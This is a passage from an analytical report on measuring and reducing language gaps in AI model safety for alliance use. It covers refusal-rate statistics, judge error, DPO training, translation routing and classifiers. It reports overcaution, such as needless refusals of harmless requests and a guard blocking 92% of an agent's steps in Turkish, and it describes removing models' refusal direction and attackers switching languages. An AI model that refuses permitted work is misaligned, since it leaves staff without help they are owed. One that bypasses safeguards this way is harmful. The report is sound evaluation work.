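The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For the needless refusals of Claude Opus 4.6, 0.37% in English and 1.09% in Arabic, the formula gives about 2,200 harmless prompts per language. The tester would expect 8 refusals in English and 24 in Arabic. For the fall in refusals of harmful requests from 87.9% to 43.9% in small models, it gives about 15. (The formula is rough for such small samples, and 20 would be safer.)

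Military questions may fall between these extremes. Distinguishing a 30% refusal rate from a 40% one takes about 350 prompts. A set of 221 prompts, the size of EdgeRunner's, could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more when refusal rates are around 40%.

Real tests often need more than 2,200 prompts. Prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than separate ones. With five variants per template and a correlation of 0.5 between them (an invented but plausible figure), a test would need 6,600 prompts instead of 2,200. Running the same prompt three times makes its result more reliable but doesn't count as testing three prompts. A tester who compares ten languages with English also has ten chances of a false alarm, and the usual correction raises 2,200 to about 3,700. Using the same requests in every language allows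 a paired analysis, which can need fewer prompts when the model tends to fail on the same requests across languages.

Someone who adapts 50 prompts a day would need about nine working weeks to prepare 2,200 in one language. An alliance could reasonably decide that detecting a gap of 0.72 points isn't worth that much of a scarce specialist's time, and test only for gaps large enough to affect the work.

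### How a judge can hide a small gap

These figures assume perfect grading. Suppose instead that a model judge catches 90% of refusals but also mistakes 5% of good answers for refusals.

| Harmless requests | True refusal rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37% | 5.31% |
| Arabic | 1.09% | 5.93% |

Most of the responses the judge labels as refusals are now not refusals. The measured gap shrinks slightly, to 0.61 points, but the added noise raises the number of prompts needed per language from 2,200 to about 22,000. If the judge made this mistake 4% of the time in Arabic instead of 5%, it would report a refusal rate of 4.94% there, and English would appear to have the higher rate.

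The same judge barely affects the large gap. The measured rates would be 79.7% and 42.3% instead of 87.9% and 43.9%, and 23 prompts per language would be enough to detect the difference.

A judge may grade answers less reliably in some languages than in others. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, the judge and a native speaker gave the same score on a five-point harm scale to 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The forum therefore advises validating a judge separately for each language.

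People need to check only some of the answers. In the example, the judge would flag about 130 of the 2,200 Arabic answers, and a reader of Arabic could check those in a day or so. That would remove the false alarms but not find the missed refusals, so the reader should also check a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the judge in the government exercise missed more than half of one model's refusals in Japanese.

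Wrong labels on the prompts similarly distort test results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a small classifier missed 9.5% of the harmful English content in one test under the original labels, but 3.1% after an adjustment for labelling noise.

### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse in more languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with RefusEU, their set of answer pairs in 12 European languages, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request *x* with a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

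loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*c*|*x*) / π₀(*c*|*x*) ) − log( π(*r*|*x*) / π₀(*r*|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and π₀ is its probability before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the refusal four times as likely and the harmful answer a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 − log ¼ = 2.77. Multiplying by β gives 1.39, σ(1.39) is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

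The loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Every chosen answer in RefusEU is a refusal, so nothing in this training discourages a model from also refusing harmless requests.

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from Llama models without a working refusal direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers, averaged over the six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the six low-resource ones.

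| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Retrained on all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Retrained on the six high-resource ones | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Retrained on English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
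| Retrained on all except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, training in all 12 languages clearly worked best. The paper draws the same conclusion for the 8-billion-parameter model, but these averages don't support it, since the small model did better in low-resource languages with any of the other three training sets. After English-only training, the share of the small model's answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

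An ally with a small language shouldn't train a model in that language alone. When the small model was trained only on Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 8.1% of requests in Latvian and 35% in English. It did no worse in Latvian (6.2%) when it was trained only on English.

RefusEU (Krasnodębska et al.) is good evidence that multilingual training reduces under-refusal, which is a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, the paper reports no test of over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests.

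Neuwinger and colleagues measured both errors in up to 60 languages. They trained four models on refusals mixed with helpful answers to similar harmless requests, first by imitation and then with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after | Maths score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
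| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Both errors became less common in the two Apertus models, while Olmo became safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests. All four models got worse at maths, which would matter to a logistics officer. The safety gains extended to languages outside the training set, so an alliance might not need training examples in every language.

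Models that reason before answering may need safety training with translated reasoning as well as translated requests. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili trained a very small reasoning model and tested it in five languages. Its average safety score was 0.66 after English-only training, 0.81 after training with translated requests, and 0.83 when the reasoning was translated too. The gain from translating the reasoning was small, and this project didn't test over-refusal either.

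An alliance that runs open-weight models has the cheaper option of correcting the harmfulness signal while the models run, as Aziz and colleagues did. When they calibrated the correction on high-resource languages alone, it helped only two of their three models. It worked better when they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. In the low-resource languages, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests then rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The correction could therefore reduce both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

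### Translating everything into English

A headquarters could instead translate every request into English before giving it to the model, then translate the answer back. If the translation were perfect, the language gap would disappear, because the model would receive only English.

If requests were translated into English before reaching the model, each user would get the English error rates, which aren't always better. Based on Opus 4.6's figures and assuming perfect translation, needless refusals for Arabic speakers would fall from 109 to 37 per 10,000 harmless requests, but harmful answers would rise from 13 to 89 per 10,000 harmful requests. For a small model that seldom refuses in Amharic, routing requests through English should greatly reduce harmful answers.

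The direct evidence for English-first routing is old. *All Languages Matter* (2023) told ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the user's language, which cut unsafe answers to non-English requests by 42% on average. Newer evidence supports the claim about consistency. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) took away AI agents' translation tool, and the three models that had relied on it most then behaved less consistently across languages. Neither result shows that English-first routing reduces over-refusal, though it plausibly would where over-refusal is lowest in English.

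Translation errors are the main drawback of working through English. *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) tested two pipelines in which a small model answered questions about a passage in two stages. One pipeline stayed in the original language, and the other translated the facts into English and the answer back.

| Language | Correct, original language | Correct, through English | Loss |
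|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 points |
| Arabic | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 points |
| Chinese | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 points |
| Hindi | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 points |

These losses are probably larger than a good translation system would cause. The same 8-billion-parameter model did all the translating, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a synonym failed. On a measure that gives credit for partial matches, the Chinese loss was 18.1 points.

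Small models can also gain from translation. When Krasnodębska and colleagues routed ordinary writing tasks through English using a separate translation model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama models wrote better answers in low-resource languages, but the 70-billion-parameter models did not benefit.

Some errors would be hard to notice. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that reasoned in English about a sentence saying a man had sent two letters to each person, and took it to mean two letters in total. The same mistake in a supply request would turn two trucks for each company into two trucks in total. Politeness, threats and hints could also be misread, so this remedy is riskiest for interpreters and intelligence analysts. Keeping the original text next to the English would at least let someone check for such errors.

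Routing through English also takes time. Agrawal and colleagues generated about 7,200 outputs on a laptop in about 8 hours, or 4 seconds each. At that speed, two extra translation steps would add about 8 seconds to a short answer. That delay is tolerable for a report but awkward for a medic talking with a patient. Better hardware would shorten it.

### Classifiers in more languages

A safeguard classifier that works in more languages can reduce under-refusal. It can reduce over-refusal only if it replaces a stricter classifier or allows the developer to make the main model refuse less.

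Developers of open classifiers now advertise support for many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites one classifier for 17 languages and another for 119, but notes that their training data relies heavily on machine-translated English. According to *SingGuard* (2026), classifiers often miss harmful requests outside English, and some still earn good accuracy scores because they flag so little. Classifiers therefore need to be tested even when their developers list many supported languages.

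Training specifically for a group of languages can nearly close the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a classifier for English and ten Indian languages whose combined accuracy score (F1) was about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. But two languages can have similar F1 scores even if the classifier raises more false alarms in one and misses more harm in the other.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything the agent did unchanged. The share of safe steps wrongly blocked by Nemotron 3.5, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic. The smaller Nemotron Nano 9B lost accuracy in a different way, as the share of attacks it caught fell by 3.1 points in German and 7.4 in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect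 than translating it.

Averages understate what a single user might experience. A purpose-built guard blocked 12% of an agent's steps on one instruction, but 92% when the instruction was translated into Turkish. A Turkish officer who gave that instruction in Turkish would have found the agent useless.

The strongest commercial models shifted by about one point at most. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't shift, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. It was evidently judging only the agent's actions, so the language of the request couldn't affect its verdicts, but it also couldn't take the user's purpose into account.

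An alliance could also translate text into English only for the classifier and give the main model the original. A bad translation could still make the classifier wrongly block text, but it couldn't corrupt the main model's answer. *Translate, then Detect* found that translating toxic posts before classifying them worked better than using off-the-shelf multilingual classifiers in 12 of 16 languages.

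### System prompts, approved languages and linguists

A shared system prompt would remove one source of differences between national deployments, but not the language gap. In Anthropic's tests, the app's prompt reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals. An alliance could write a prompt meant to have the opposite effect, explaining that medics and ammunition officers will ask about dangerous things. How well that would work in each language is untested.

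It may be safer to keep the shared prompt in English. When *Disentangling Language Effects* translated the system prompt and tool descriptions for four closed models into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, the models used a web retrieval tool for harmful requests 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often. This result doesn't show how the models' final answers changed, and it doesn't cover over-refusal.

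An approved-language list would show staff the languages in which testing supports using the model. The forum's similar proposal for testers calls for full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety check for the rest. An alliance could turn those tiers into rules on whether staff may use the model freely, only with a human check, or not at all. The list would steer staff away from languages with many needless refusals, but it would not make the model any less likely to refuse.

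A rule limiting use to listed languages would do little about misuse unless software enforced it, because an attacker can pick any language. For this reason, the forum wants adversarial tests to cover more languages than ordinary tests do. A filter that rejected unlisted languages would stop some harmful requests, but it would also refuse every legitimate request in those languages. No published trial appears to have measured either effect.

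Sending refused reports to a human linguist repairs the damage from over-refusal but doesn't prevent it. This would suit the hypothetical pipeline that lost 100 of 2,000 Arabic reports. If the software recorded each refusal and resent the report once, some summaries would probably come through, since refusals often vary from run to run. A linguist would then handle at most 100 reports instead of 2,000. Vague summaries and harmful answers don't trigger a referral, so the linguist could catch them only by also checking a sample of ordinary output. The case for referral rests on reasoning, not a trial, and depends on having a linguist available who reads the language.
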